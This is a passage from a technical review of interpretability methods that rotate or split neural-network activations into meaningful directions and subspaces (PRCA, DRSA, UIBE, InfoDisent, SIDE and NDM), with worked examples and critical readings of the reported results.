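| (0.956, 0.292) | uncentred PCA | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| (1, 0) | ordinary PCA | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | reading the model's weights | 1 | 0 |

PRCA finds a direction with the highest possible mean relevance, as intended. It does better than ordinary PCA, which picks the one coordinate that has no effect, but PRCA's direction also includes a large amount of that coordinate.

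The coordinate's mean causes this. Chormai and colleagues say that PRCA can ignore high-variance directions to which the model does not respond, and in this example the variances do not enter Σ at all. But because c is constant, E[acᵀ] depends on the mean activation, (3, 1), and the direction with the highest relevance lies exactly halfway between that mean and c. Tilting u towards the first coordinate increases uᵀa a lot and reduces uᵀc only a little, so their product rises. The complement's relevance of −1.08 cancels the excess.

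Suppose the first coordinate detects grass and the second detects a dog's face. For an average image, grass accounts for 1.42 of the PRCA score of 2.08, and the face for 0.66. The PRCA heatmap would show grass as the main evidence for a dog, although grass has no effect on the model's prediction. Grass would score −1.42 in the complement's heatmap, so the two heatmaps together correctly give it a total of zero. Comparisons between images would be just as misleading, since 84 per cent of the variance in the PRCA score comes from the grass coordinate.

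The score of 2.08 is how much the output falls when we remove the PRCA component from the activation (3, 1). Removing it leaves (1.50, −1.08), and the output drops from 1 to −1.08. But this drop measures only the effect of changing both coordinates together. The calculation also relies on an activation with a negative second coordinate, which a layer ending in a ReLU could never produce.

The same excess appears in real networks. Chormai and colleagues report the total relevance of a single PRCA direction in VGG16-TV, a 16-layer image classifier with weights from the TorchVision software library. With LRP, the direction scored 13.63 and the entire layer scored 11.47. With Shapley values, the direction scored 44.69 and the layer scored 17.22, so all the other directions combined scored −27.47. Large scores are therefore cancelling, though this does not prove that the direction includes features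 the network ignores.

Anyone using PRCA should therefore report the complement's relevance and show its heatmap. It is also worth checking which directions the output responds to, regardless of activation size. One way is to compute the leading eigenvector of E[ccᵀ], which is (0, 1) in the example.

### Dividing a layer with DRSA

A single subspace may combine several kinds of evidence, so DRSA divides the layer into K subspaces whose sizes the user chooses. Its data points are activations at individual locations in images, so one may correspond to a face and another to a ball.

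For each subspace k and data point n, DRSA keeps the positive part of the relevance, R⁺ₖₙ = max(0, Rₖₙ). It then combines these values in two steps, which the paper calls poolings:

Sₖ = √(average over n of (R⁺ₖₙ)²),

J = (average over k of √Sₖ)².

Training searches for the orthogonal matrix that maximises J. The first pooling favours subspaces whose relevance is concentrated in a few data points, because squaring gives large values more weight. The second favours dividing relevance evenly among the subspaces, because square roots give large values less weight.

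Suppose there are two locations, each with a relevance of 4 to divide between two subspaces:

| Division | Subspace 1 at the two locations | Subspace 2 at the two locations | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each subspace specialises | 4 and 0 | 0 and 4 | 2.83 |
| Both respond equally everywhere | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 2 |
| One subspace takes everything | 4 and 4 | 0 and 0 | 1 |

No formula gives the best matrix, so DRSA finds one by repeated adjustment:

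1. Rescale the activations and context vectors, which makes training more stable.
2. Start from a random orthogonal matrix U and divide its columns into K blocks.
3. Move U a small step in the direction that increases J.
4. Restore orthogonality by replacing U with U(UᵀU)^(−1/2).
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, for 5,000 iterations in the paper's experiments.
6. Run the procedure from three random starts and keep the result with the highest J.

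This took about 10 minutes on one graphics card for a layer with 512 channels and an hour for one with 1,536. The search can stop at a local maximum, so a different start may lead to different subspaces. The subspaces from different runs are worth comparing, because choosing the run with the highest J does not show whether they match. Individual columns within a block have no meaning of their own, since rotating them among themselves leaves every Rₖ unchanged.

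DRSA shares PRCA's weakness because it discards negative relevance. Suppose every input in the earlier example had the mean activation (3, 1), and we divided the layer into two one-dimensional subspaces. Dividing it along the original axes would separate the coordinate the model uses from the one it ignores, and would give J = 0.25. Dividing it into PRCA's direction and its complement would give J = 0.52, even though the complement's relevance of −1.08 cancels part of the 2.08 in PRCA's direction. DRSA would therefore select the second division.

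### Relevance instead of independence

DRSA resembles ICA in form, and it becomes a version of ICA when the activations are whitened, c equals a, every subspace has one dimension, and the second pooling uses squares instead of square roots. Maximising J is then the same as maximising the sum of E[(uₖᵀa)⁴] over the directions uₖ, which equals the sum of the kurtoses of the projections uₖᵀa plus a constant.

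This is ICA only for sources with heavy tails. The two uniform sources in the earlier table have negative kurtosis, so maximising kurtosis would choose the 45-degree rotation, where the coordinates are most dependent.

DRSA, as used in practice, meets none of the four conditions, so its subspaces may be strongly dependent. PRCA isn't designed to produce independent parts either. In the example with the grass and the face, the original coordinates are uncorrelated, but PRCA's direction and its complement have a correlation of −0.80.

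Independence selects quantities that vary separately in the data, while relevance selects the parts of the activation that the output depends on. Someone looking for the visual evidence behind a decision may reasonably prefer relevance, because a layer contains a lot of information that has nothing to do with any given class. However, changing one relevance-based subspace while holding the others fixed may produce an activation that no real image would. Relevance also can't identify the true factors that generated the images, because it depends on what the network uses.

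### Testing the subspaces by removing patches

The main experiments used three networks and 50 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Two of the networks were versions of VGG16, and the third was NFNet-F0, a newer and more accurate design. The researchers also tested a ResNet18 on seven kinds of scene from the Places365 dataset. For each class, they took 10,000 activations, from 20 random locations in each of 500 training images. They evaluated the results on separate validation images.

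The test, called patch-flipping, is a version of the deletion test from the wavelet experiments. It divides the image into 16-by-16-pixel squares and removes them from most to least relevant. An algorithm fills each gap from its surroundings, which reduces the artefacts that a plain grey square would introduce. The score is the area under the curve of the class's output as the squares are removed, so lower is better.

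For PRCA, the heatmap shows only the relevance that passes through one direction. The baselines were a random direction, the single most relevant feature map, and the first direction of uncentred PCA:

| Direction | VGG16-TV with LRP | NFNet-F0 with LRP | VGG16-TV with Shapley values | ResNet18 with LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 5.97 | 3.75 | 5.30 | 3.60 |
| Random | 9.28 | 5.46 | 8.82 | 4.81 |
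| Most relevant feature map | 7.67 | 4.55 | 7.30 | 3.98 |
| PCA | 7.92 | 6.64 | 6.07 | 3.89 |
| PRCA | 5.36 | 3.84 | 5.75 | 3.80 |

PRCA had the best score of any single direction in every setting, although its lead over PCA on ResNet18 was much smaller than the error bar of up to 0.42. On NFNet-F0, PCA did worse than a random direction, so choosing a direction by its variance can be misleading.

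On VGG16-TV with LRP, one PRCA direction outperformed the whole layer, but the other three settings in the table do not show this advantage. Chormai and colleagues suggest that PRCA suppresses negative signals in the layer that would otherwise hide moderately relevant features. Patch-flipping is also a poor test for the problem with grass, because it depends on the order of the patches and not the size of their scores. If the dog's face and the grass were both near the top of the ranking, the output would fall early either way.

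To test DRSA, the researchers made a heatmap for each of four subspaces and removed the top patches from all four in parallel. If the subspaces are well chosen, their heatmaps should highlight different parts of the image. The most informative baseline is DSA, which replaces c with a in DRSA and so learns from the activations but not from the model's response. Another baseline, NetDissect, groups filters by the labelled concept each one matches best.

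| Division | VGG16-TV with LRP | NFNet-F0 with LRP | VGG16-TV with Shapley values | ResNet18 with LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsplit | 5.97 | 3.75 | 5.54 | 3.60 |
| Four random subspaces | 4.07 | 3.39 | 2.96 | 3.23 |
| NetDissect | 3.36 | not tested | 3.30 | not tested |
| DSA | 3.20 | 1.96 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| DRSA | 2.81 | 1.96 | 2.52 | 2.16 |

DRSA was best or tied for best throughout, but its use of relevance accounts for only a small part of the improvement on VGG16-TV with LRP. Of the 3.16 drop in the score, 1.90 came from splitting the layer at random, 0.87 from learning from the activations, and 0.39 from adding the model's response. On NFNet-F0, adding the model's response made no difference to the score.

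A random split probably helps so much partly because of how the test works. With four heatmaps, the test can select up to four times as many patches at each step as with one, so the unsplit score may not be comparable with the others. With Shapley values, random subspaces even score lower, and so better, than NetDissect's labelled concepts, so a low score does not mean that the subspaces are meaningful to people.

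The paper's second measure, separability, directly measures whether the heatmaps highlight different places. It is the sum of the highest score at each pixel, minus the largest heatmap total. DRSA did beat DSA on this measure on NFNet-F0, by 1.94 to 1.13. But positive and negative scores that cancel can inflate it. Suppose an image has two pixels, each with a total relevance of 3. Heatmaps of (3, 0) and (0, 3) have a separability of 3, while heatmaps of (5, −2) and (−2, 5) have a separability of 7, although both pairs describe the same prediction.

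DRSA generally still outperformed DSA in tests on other layers of VGG16 and with between 2 and 16 subspaces. None of these tests shows how many subspaces a user should choose.

### Three uses

The first use is finding shortcuts, which researchers often call Clever Hans effects after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. VGG16-TV relies partly on watermarks in Chinese characters to recognise cartons, because many carton photographs in its training data had them. Chormai and colleagues divided a layer into four subspaces using carton images and found that the fourth highlighted the watermarks.

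They then labelled 100 other carton images by hand, 42 of which had a watermark. When a watermarked image was paired with an unmarked one, the watermarked image had the higher relevance in the fourth subspace in 90.9 per cent of pairs. The best cluster from SpRAy, an earlier method that groups similar heatmaps, achieved 84.2 per cent. With so few images, the difference could be due to chance.

They also used the subspace to correct the classifier. The correction subtracts from the carton score only the relevance that exceeds the subspace's average for carton images, because the subspace also contains some legitimate evidence. They tested it on images of cartons and four similar classes, such as crates and envelopes, with watermarks added to a quarter of the images that were not cartons. The watermarks reduced the original model's accuracy from about 82 to 76 per cent, and the correction recovered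 3.6 percentage points. Retraining the last layer on watermarked images recovered 4.8 points, but it requires knowing about the watermark in advance and creating suitable examples, whereas DRSA needs only a person who can recognise the problem in a heatmap.

This is the strongest evidence that a DRSA subspace can correspond to something specific. The researchers added the watermarks themselves, so they knew what had changed, and subtracting that subspace's relevance helped more than subtracting any other subspace's.

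The second use is learning about the data. For six kinds of butterfly, the researchers fitted eight subspaces to an early stage of NFNet-F0. They matched a subspace to a species if the 75th percentile of its relevance for that species exceeded the 85th percentile for all butterflies, which gave ten matches. One subspace responded to white dots on both monarchs and admirals, another to the orange and black pattern of monarchs, and a third to yellow surfaces on ringlets and sulphurs. An ordinary heatmap would show which part of a wing matters, but not that two species share a pattern. The pattern names come from looking at the heatmaps, but nobody tested them by editing the wings.

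The third use concerns manipulated explanations. An attacker can alter an image so that it looks the same and receives almost the same prediction, but its heatmap resembles a target heatmap from an unrelated image. Chormai and colleagues did this to 50 photographs of Tibetan terriers, then split each manipulated heatmap into the part from the first PRCA direction and the remainder. The PRCA part was closer to the original heatmap than to the target. Most of the target appeared in the remainder, together with a negative copy of some of the original. With more PRCA directions, the PRCA part came to resemble the target. The experiment covers one class and one layer, and the attacker was not trying to fool PRCA, so it is not evidence that PRCA is a reliable defence.

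### Choosing what a smaller network should learn

More recent work uses PRCA to train networks instead of explaining them. Knowledge distillation trains a small "student" network to imitate a large "teacher", often by matching its hidden layers as well as its outputs. If the student only needs to distinguish between a few classes, much of the information in the teacher's layers is irrelevant. *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) presents SubDistill, which uses PRCA to choose the part of each layer that the student should match.

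They first had to fix PRCA. For each image, they measured relevance to the teacher's margin, the gap between its first and second choices. On a task with different cat breeds, the leading PRCA directions mostly contributed to two classes that already had large margins. When the network kept only those directions, its accuracy on the other classes was close to zero. The network regained full accuracy only when they added directions with negative eigenvalues, which the original method ranks last, so a negative mean relevance is not a reason to discard a direction.

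Their version subtracts the mean activation and uses the leading eigenvectors of

E[acᵀ + caᵀ] + (2/β)E[aaᵀ] + 2βE[ccᵀ],

where a is now the centred activation. The second term favours directions in which the activations vary, and the third favours directions to which the output responds. The number β sets the balance, and they choose it so that neither term dominates merely because of its scale. No direction can have a negative score under this objective. On the cat task, it recovered the original accuracy with about 100 dimensions.

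The new version also solves the example with the grass and the face. Once we subtract the mean, E[acᵀ + caᵀ] is zero because c is constant, so the original PRCA could not choose between directions. With the two added terms and the recommended β, the direction (0, 1) scores 2.29 and (1, 0) scores 1.91. The method picks the coordinate that the model uses, but the ignored coordinate's score is not much lower because that coordinate varies so much. The scores also no longer measure only relevance, so they do not divide up the output.

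SubDistill produced better student networks than earlier distillation methods in most of its tests. With a large convolutional network as the teacher network and a small one designed for phones as the student, SubDistill's student distinguished wading birds with 96.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 91.3 per cent for the best competing method. In a separate comparison, the heatmaps of SubDistill's students also resembled the teacher's more closely than those of students trained with other methods.

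PRCA seems to account for only a little of the improvement. Replacing it with ordinary PCA reduced accuracy from 96.8 to 96.5 per cent for wading birds and from 89.1 to 88.9 for trucks, but raised it from 73.1 to 75.1 for cats. Leaving out the step that centres the student's activations reduced accuracy more, to 93.3, 83.6 and 69.7 per cent respectively. The small gap between PRCA and PCA may be partly due to the repair, since the second term in the new objective is the matrix that PCA uses. Another possible reason is that the directions in which these teachers' activations vary most are largely the ones they use, so choosing a basis by relevance adds little.

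## Learning rotations from sparse responses in image classifiers

PRCA and DRSA choose directions by how much they contribute to the output. Another criterion is that few directions respond at once. A small patch of a photograph usually shows only a few of the things a classifier can recognise, so if each direction represented one such thing, most directions would be inactive for any given patch. Several methods look for a rotation that makes responses sparse in this way, without using concept labels.

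### Making each patch nearly one-hot

Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, work with the last convolutional layer of an image classifier. At each location p, this layer produces an activation xₚ of D numbers, which describes one patch of the image. Their method, UIBE, learns D orthonormal directions wᵢ and turns each into a detector,

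yₚᵢ = σ((wᵢᵀxₚ − bᵢ)/Mᵢ).

Here σ is the sigmoid function (which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1), bᵢ is a threshold, and Mᵢ sets how gradually the detector switches on. For a patch of a red car, the detectors for "car" and "red" should respond, but not those for "plane", "sky" or "white". Within each group of mutually exclusive concepts, the response should be one-hot, with exactly one detector on.

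Let qₚᵢ be yₚᵢ divided by the sum of all the responses to patch p. Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

| Loss | Formula | Weight | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | −Σᵢ qₚᵢ log₂ qₚᵢ, averaged over patches | 2 | few detectors responding to each patch |
| Maximum activation | −Σᵢ qₚᵢ log₂ yₚᵢ, averaged over patches | 5 | at least one confident response |
| Inactive classifier | ReLU(ν − average of yₚᵢ^γ)/ν, averaged over detectors | 5 | every detector responding to some patches |
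| Maximum margin | 1/M | 0.5 | a wide gap between "on" and "off" |

The sparsity loss is not enough alone, because it depends only on the relative sizes of the responses. Two detectors with responses of 0.09 and 0.01 have the same sparsity loss as two with 0.9 and 0.1, although neither detector in the weaker pair has recognised anything. The maximum activation loss is higher for the weaker pair, at 3.79 compared with 0.47. The inactive classifier loss prevents a few detectors from producing all the responses. In a typical setting with 512 directions, it penalises any detector that responds to fewer than about one patch in 730. Without it, the learned basis scored worse than the network's own axes on one of the paper's two measures.

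The losses encourage more sparsity than the example of the red car justifies. If k detectors respond fully and the rest are off, the maximum activation loss is zero for any k, but the sparsity loss is log₂ k. Training therefore pushes the detectors towards one response rather than two, even when a patch shows both a car and the colour red.

### Scoring directions against labelled concepts

The learned directions have no names, so the researchers compare them with Broden, a collection of images in which people have labelled about 1,200 concepts. Each detector gets the name of the concept it matches best by intersection over union (IoU), the area the detector and the label share divided by the total area they cover together. Its score is the IoU for that concept on held-out images.

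The paper then defines two measures, S¹ and S², as integrals over all thresholds. S¹ simplifies to the sum of every direction's IoU, and S² to the sum of the highest IoU for each concept. If two directions match "sky" with IoUs of 0.3 and 0.2, and a third matches "car" with 0.1, S¹ is 0.6 and S² is 0.4.

UIBE improved both measures on a ResNet18, but on a VGG16 it clearly improved only S¹. A 2024 follow-up by Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens, in *Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers*, gives figures for a ResNet50:

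| Basis | S¹ | S² |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own axes | 90.82 | 16.24 |
| UIBE | 124.73 | 18.47 |
| UIBE with a loss based on the classifier | 131.73 | 26.94 |

The added loss moves a patch's activation backwards along the direction that responds to it until the detector switches off. It rewards directions for which this shift makes the network's prediction as uncertain as possible. Adding this loss raised S² by 46 per cent, so information about the classifier's output can help find recognisable concepts.

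These scores are low in absolute terms. The layer has 2,048 directions, so an S¹ of 124.73 means an average IoU of only 0.06. S² is much lower than S¹ because many directions match the same concepts. UIBE had a higher S¹ but a lower S² than a supervised method that learned 660 directions from labels for objects and their parts. The 2023 paper suggests that one concept can occupy several directions, which a supervised method with one direction per concept would miss. But on VGG16 even the network's own axes had a higher S¹ than the supervised directions, so a higher S¹ may largely reflect repeated matches to the same concepts.

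### Sparse responses can be dependent

One-hot detectors are dependent for the same reason as the earlier indicators for red, green and blue. If exactly one of ten detectors responds to each patch, and each responds equally often, their total correlation is 0.95 nats, although the mutual information between any two is only 0.01 nats.

If the ten detectors were independent and each still responded to a tenth of the patches, 35 per cent of patches would get no response and 26 per cent would get two or more. UIBE's losses penalise both outcomes, so they favour the dependent code.

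UIBE also requires orthogonal directions, partly because Doumanoglou and his co-authors expect unrelated concepts, such as "car" and "red", to have orthogonal directions. In support, they report an average angle of 85.7 degrees between the supervised directions for ResNet18. This is weak evidence, because random directions in 512 dimensions are typically within 2.5 degrees of orthogonal. The smallest angle was 45.5 degrees, which suggests that some concepts need directions far from orthogonal. They acknowledge that the method does not fit positively correlated concepts, such as a car and its wheels.

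*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) drops the requirement that directions be orthogonal. Each concept then needs one direction for reading its strength from an activation and another for changing it, whereas in an orthonormal basis the two are the same. With the earlier coordinates x₁ and x₂ − 0.8x₁, for example, one reads x₁ along (1, 0), but raising it by 1 while holding the other coordinate fixed changes the person's (x₁, x₂) by (1, 0.8).

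To estimate the direction for changing a concept, they divide the covariance between the activation and the concept's strength by the variance of that strength. This works if the concept's strength is independent of the other concepts' strengths, which isn't the case when concepts are mutually exclusive. In their synthetic test, each patch contained one of three concepts, so the strengths of any two concepts had a correlation of −0.40. If the true directions are s₁, s₂ and s₃, applying the formula to all patches gives s₁ − 0.4s₂ − 0.4s₃ for the first concept instead of s₁.

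They solve this by using only patches where the concept is present. In the synthetic data, the other two concepts are always absent from these patches, and the remaining variation in the concepts' strengths is independent. The formula recovered the true directions, but the researchers had generated data that satisfied its assumption of independence. Real photographs may not satisfy it, because a patch that looks more like a car may also look more like a wheel.

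They tested the method on a ResNet18 with 512 directions. To measure influence, they moved activations along each direction and recorded how consistently the class probabilities changed, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Basis | Patches with a response | Responses per patch | Precision | S¹ | S² | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own axes | 49% | 1.79 | 0.69 | 34.6 | 18.7 | 0.69 |
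| PCA | 77% | 10.05 | 0.25 | 19.4 | 5.6 | 0.74 |
| Learned direction pairs | 86% | 1.28 | 0.81 | 50.3 | 37.0 | 0.63 |

The learned directions were much sparser and matched more concepts, but they had the least influence on the output. PCA directions had the most influence but matched the labels worst. A basis whose directions people can name may therefore not be the one that best describes what the classifier uses. The learned detectors also found only about a fifth of the patches labelled with their concept, so a concept may be present even when its detector is off.

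### InfoDisent

UIBE requires few responses to each patch. InfoDisent, which Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor (2024), in *InfoDisent*, introduced, aims for few channels in each prediction. An ordinary image classifier averages each channel of its last layer over the image, multiplies the averages by a matrix of class weights, and converts the resulting scores to probabilities with a softmax. InfoDisent freezes the rest of the network, known as the backbone, and replaces this final stage, the classification head:

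1. It multiplies the activation at every location by a trained orthogonal matrix U.
2. For each new channel, it adds the highest positive value to the lowest negative value.
3. It multiplies the results by a matrix without negative weights and applies a softmax.

If a channel has the values 5, 1, 0 and −2 at four locations, its average is 1, but step 2 gives 5 − 2 = 3. Only two locations affect the result, so the method can easily show where a channel's evidence came from. To show what the channel represents, it displays the five training images that activate the channel most strongly.

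Because step 2 takes the highest and lowest values, training can favor some rotations over others. With ordinary averaging, adjusting the class weights could undo any rotation, so every U would allow the same predictions. Struski and colleagues train U and the class weights to predict the correct labels, with no separate penalty for dependence.

The non-negative weights are meant to allow only "positive reasoning", in which channels count in favour of a class. But the value from step 2 can be negative, and the channel then lowers the score of every class that uses it.

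InfoDisent measures how concentrated a prediction is by multiplying each channel's value by its class weight, sorting the results by absolute size, and counting how many it takes to reach 95 per cent of the total. Contributions of 6, 3, 0.8 and 0.2 would require three channels. The paper plots the distributions of these counts but gives no averages. InfoDisent consistently needed far fewer channels than the original classifiers, but there can still be too many to interpret. For one ImageNet image in a later paper, 21 of the 768 channels had an activation above 0.2, and the top four supplied only 30 per cent of the class score.

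The effect on accuracy depended on the dataset:

| Dataset | Network | Original accuracy (%) | InfoDisent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, cropped | ResNet-34 | 82.4 | 83.5 |
| Birds, full images | DenseNet-121 | 78.2 | 80.6 |
| Cars, cropped | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 91.0 | 90.2 |
| Dogs, full images | ResNet-50 | 87.4 | 86.6 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 81.1 | 79.2 |
| ImageNet | Swin-S | 83.4 | 81.4 |
| ImageNet | MaxViT | 83.4 | 83.3 |

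Accuracy usually rose on birds, but it fell slightly on dogs for all three networks tested. The three ImageNet networks in the table, all transformers, lost between 0.1 and 2 percentage points.

Struski and colleagues' results do not establish their claim that the pooling encourages channels that are "independent of each other". They measured linear correlation between channels in 14 combinations of dataset and network. The correlation fell in nine, stayed the same in three and rose in two, including ConvNeXt-Large on ImageNet, where the coefficient nearly tripled from 3.0 to 8.7. InfoDisent can therefore concentrate predictions while making the channels more strongly correlated.

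A user study also suggests that the explanations are only moderately clear. Participants saw explanations for the model's two most likely classes and had to say which one the model had predicted. They were right 59 per cent of the time on ImageNet and 65 per cent on birds, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

### SIDE

*SIDE* (Dubovik, Struski et al., 2025) shortens InfoDisent's explanations by removing most of the connections between channels and classes. It first trains the model with a loss that drives many weights to zero, then keeps only the largest, up to an average of A per class. Further training recovers the accuracy lost in pruning. InfoDisent keeps its weights non-negative by taking absolute values, so a weight that reaches zero can grow again. *SIDE* uses a ReLU instead, which keeps such a connection switched off.

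SIDE also replaces the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class. A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same probabilities (73 and 27 per cent) as scores of −5 and −6. With sigmoids, the first pair gives 99 and 98 per cent, and the second gives less than 1 per cent for both classes. One can therefore explain a class's probability without referring to every other class. A final stage of training encourages the model to give only the correct class a probability above 50 per cent.

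The third change gives SIDE more channels than the backbone. On ImageNet, SIDE computed 1,340 channels from the backbone's 768. A 768-dimensional space cannot contain 1,340 mutually orthogonal directions, so SIDE is no longer a rotation of the original layer.

| Dataset and network | Original accuracy (%) | InfoDisent (%) | SIDE (%) | Channels per SIDE explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 83.2 | 83.0 | 82.7 | 6.3 |
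| Cars, ResNet-50 | 93.1 | 92.9 | 92.8 | 7.9 |
| Dogs, ResNet-50 | 87.4 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 6.5 |
| ImageNet, SwinV2-S, A = 10 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 82.6 | 8.6 |
| ImageNet, SwinV2-S, A = 7 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 81.6 | 6.9 |

An explanation with seven or eight channels is short enough for a person to inspect, and SIDE lost little accuracy by making explanations this short. On ImageNet, it was more accurate than InfoDisent. But the claim that SIDE's explanations are more than 300 times smaller on the ResNet-50 datasets exaggerates the difference, because Dubovik and colleagues count all 2,048 of InfoDisent's channels, including those that contribute almost nothing. Applying the 95 per cent count to both methods would be fairer.

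### Does the new head explain the original classifier?

InfoDisent and SIDE explain their own predictions, which may differ from the original classifier's. Neither paper reports how often its model's predictions match the original's, and agreement can vary widely even when accuracy is similar. MaxViT was right on 83.4 per cent of ImageNet images and its InfoDisent version on 83.3 per cent, so they could agree on anywhere from 66.7 per cent of images, if they made mistakes on entirely different ones, to 99.9 per cent. For SIDE with A = 10, the range is 66.0 to 99.2 per cent. Agreement is probably towards the upper end, since both heads use the same frozen features, but this needs measuring.

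Even perfect agreement would not show that the two models reach their decisions in the same way. Suppose a channel that detects grass has values of 8, 0, 0 and 0 at four locations in one image, and 2 at all four in another. The original head averages the values and gets 2 for both images, so it treats them alike. InfoDisent's pooling gives 8 for the first and 2 for the second, so grass would appear as much stronger evidence in its explanation of the first image.

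Training contributes to the problem because the new heads learn from the correct labels. When the original classifier makes a mistake, training rewards the heads for disagreeing with it, although mistakes are often what a user most wants to explain. Training the heads on the original classifier's outputs would make them imitate it better. Evaluations should report agreement separately for images that the original classifier gets wrong.

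A network that ends in averaging and a linear layer can keep its original head. After training InfoDisent, one can insert its U into the original network and undo it in the original class weights, as with any orthogonal matrix. Each class score is then the sum of one contribution per channel, plus the bias. Applying the 95 per cent count to these contributions would show how much of the sparsity comes from the rotation and how much from the new head. This substitution is not possible in general for SIDE, because it adds channels and prunes weights.

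The 2025 direction-pair method of Doumanoglou and colleagues also keeps the original classifier. It explains the difference between the classifier's score for an image and its score for an artificial baseline where every detector is undecided. In networks with average pooling, the contribution of each concept in each patch is the concept's strength minus its baseline strength, multiplied by the effect of the concept's direction on the class score. These contributions do not account for the whole difference, so the method adds a correction for imperfect training and a residual for whatever the learned directions miss. A large residual would show that the named concepts explain only part of the prediction. A replacement head does not provide this check, because its contributions can add up exactly to a score that the original classifier never produced.

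## Splitting a language model's activations into independent subspaces

Detectors for mutually exclusive concepts are dependent, so a method that aims for independent units has to put such concepts in the same unit. Huang and Hahn's method for language models, neighbour distance minimisation (NDM), does this by rotating a layer's activations and splitting them into subspaces, each of which should hold a whole group of mutually exclusive concepts.

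A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. NDM divides this activation. In this literature, a "feature" is a property of the text that the model represents, such as the previous token being "the".

### Groups of features that exclude one another

Huang and Hahn suppose that many features form groups in which at most one feature is active at a time, and that separate groups are independent of each other. For example, if the previous token is "the", it cannot be any other token, and if the subject of a sentence is Alice, it cannot be Bob.

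Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them non-orthogonal directions, which is known as superposition. Overlapping directions cause errors only when their features are active together. Features in the same group are never active together, so they can share a small subspace. Features from different groups are often active together, so training should push their directions apart until each group has a subspace orthogonal to the others.

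Huang and Hahn checked this with a toy network that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. The network compresses a list of features x into a shorter vector h = Wx and reconstructs them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). They used 40 features, 12 dimensions and two groups of 20. Each group was inactive a quarter of the time and otherwise had one active feature, with a random value between 0 and 1, so each feature was active 3.75 per cent of the time. If the features had been independently active at that rate, a group would have had two or more active 17 per cent of the time, so allowing only one active feature per group is a stronger condition than sparsity. The trained network left 5.9 per cent of the variance unexplained. Features in the same group overlapped, but every feature in one group was orthogonal to every feature in the other.

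The groups separated less clearly when each was inactive 75 per cent of the time. They were then active together on only 6 per cent of inputs, down from 56 per cent, so sharing dimensions harmed the network's performance less. Rare concepts in a real model may therefore share dimensions even when they are independent.

Other theoretical work gives the hypothesis some support. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) predicts one orthogonal subspace for each conditionally independent factor behind the data, if the network represents the factors separately. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports near-orthogonal subspaces for two ways of inferring a task. These subspaces formed only later in training, and the paper explains them only tentatively. However, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that two different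 features can have almost the same direction and still be readable. Features must be nearly orthogonal only if the vectors that write and read them have lengths close to 1.

### How the algorithm works

NDM uses only the activations, without labels or the model's output. Write h for an activation and R for an orthogonal matrix. The procedure for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 768-dimensional activations, is:

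1. Start with R as the identity matrix. Compute Rh and cut it into 24 blocks of 32 coordinates.
2. For each activation in a batch of 128, and for each block separately, find the nearest neighbour among about 410,000 other activations.
3. Adjust R to reduce the average distance to these neighbours, while keeping it orthogonal.
4. After 20,000 steps, and every 8,000 steps from then on, estimate the mutual information between each pair of blocks with KSG and divide it by the pair's total number of dimensions.
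5. Merge the pairs with the highest values above a threshold of 0.04, up to three pairs at a time, and continue training. Stop when no pair exceeds the threshold, or after 100,000 steps.

To see why short distances between neighbouring points indicate a good partition, suppose that three mutually exclusive features lie in the xy plane and two more lie along the z axis. If the blocks are xy and z, the points in the first block fall on three lines. If the blocks are xz and y, the points in the first block spread over an area, because x and z come from different groups and vary independently. With 10,000 points, typical gaps between neighbours are on the order of 1/10,000 along a line of length 1, but 1/100 in a square of side 1. Minimising the distances therefore favours the first partition. It also tends to lower the total correlation between blocks, by the entropy argument given earlier.

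On the toy network with two groups, NDM started with six two-dimensional blocks and merged them into two six-dimensional blocks, each depending almost entirely on one group. With 160 features in 32 dimensions or 400 in 64, the final partition was close to the true one but imperfect, mainly because the optimization of R got stuck in local minima. Randomly remixing the worst blocks reduced this problem in the toy networks but did not help with language models. The researchers chose toy networks whose groups were clearly orthogonal, so these tests show that NDM can find such a structure when it exists.

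Under the merging threshold, two 32-dimensional blocks can share up to 0.04 × 64 = 2.56 nats of mutual information and stay separate. If this were spread evenly over 32 pairs of Gaussian coordinates, each pair would have a correlation of 0.38. The KSG estimator can also be inaccurate in this many dimensions. "Independent" here means less dependent than under other partitions. The estimated mutual information did fall considerably after training.

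### Patching one subspace at a time

Nobody knows the true feature groups of GPT-2 Small, but researchers have worked out in detail how it performs two simple tasks. Huang and Hahn use these mechanisms, called circuits, to check whether a given piece of information is mostly in one block.

Their tool is subspace patching. They run the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one that differs in the information of interest. They then repeat the clean run, but replace block s of the activation with its value from the corrupted run:

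h_patched = h_clean + RₛᵀRₛ(h_corrupt − h_clean),

where Rₛ consists of the rows of R that belong to block s. The resulting change in the output is the block's effect. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) uses the same kind of replacement in a supervised method, which trains the subspace itself so that patching it transfers a variable the researchers have named in advance. NDM fixes its blocks before anyone chooses a variable.

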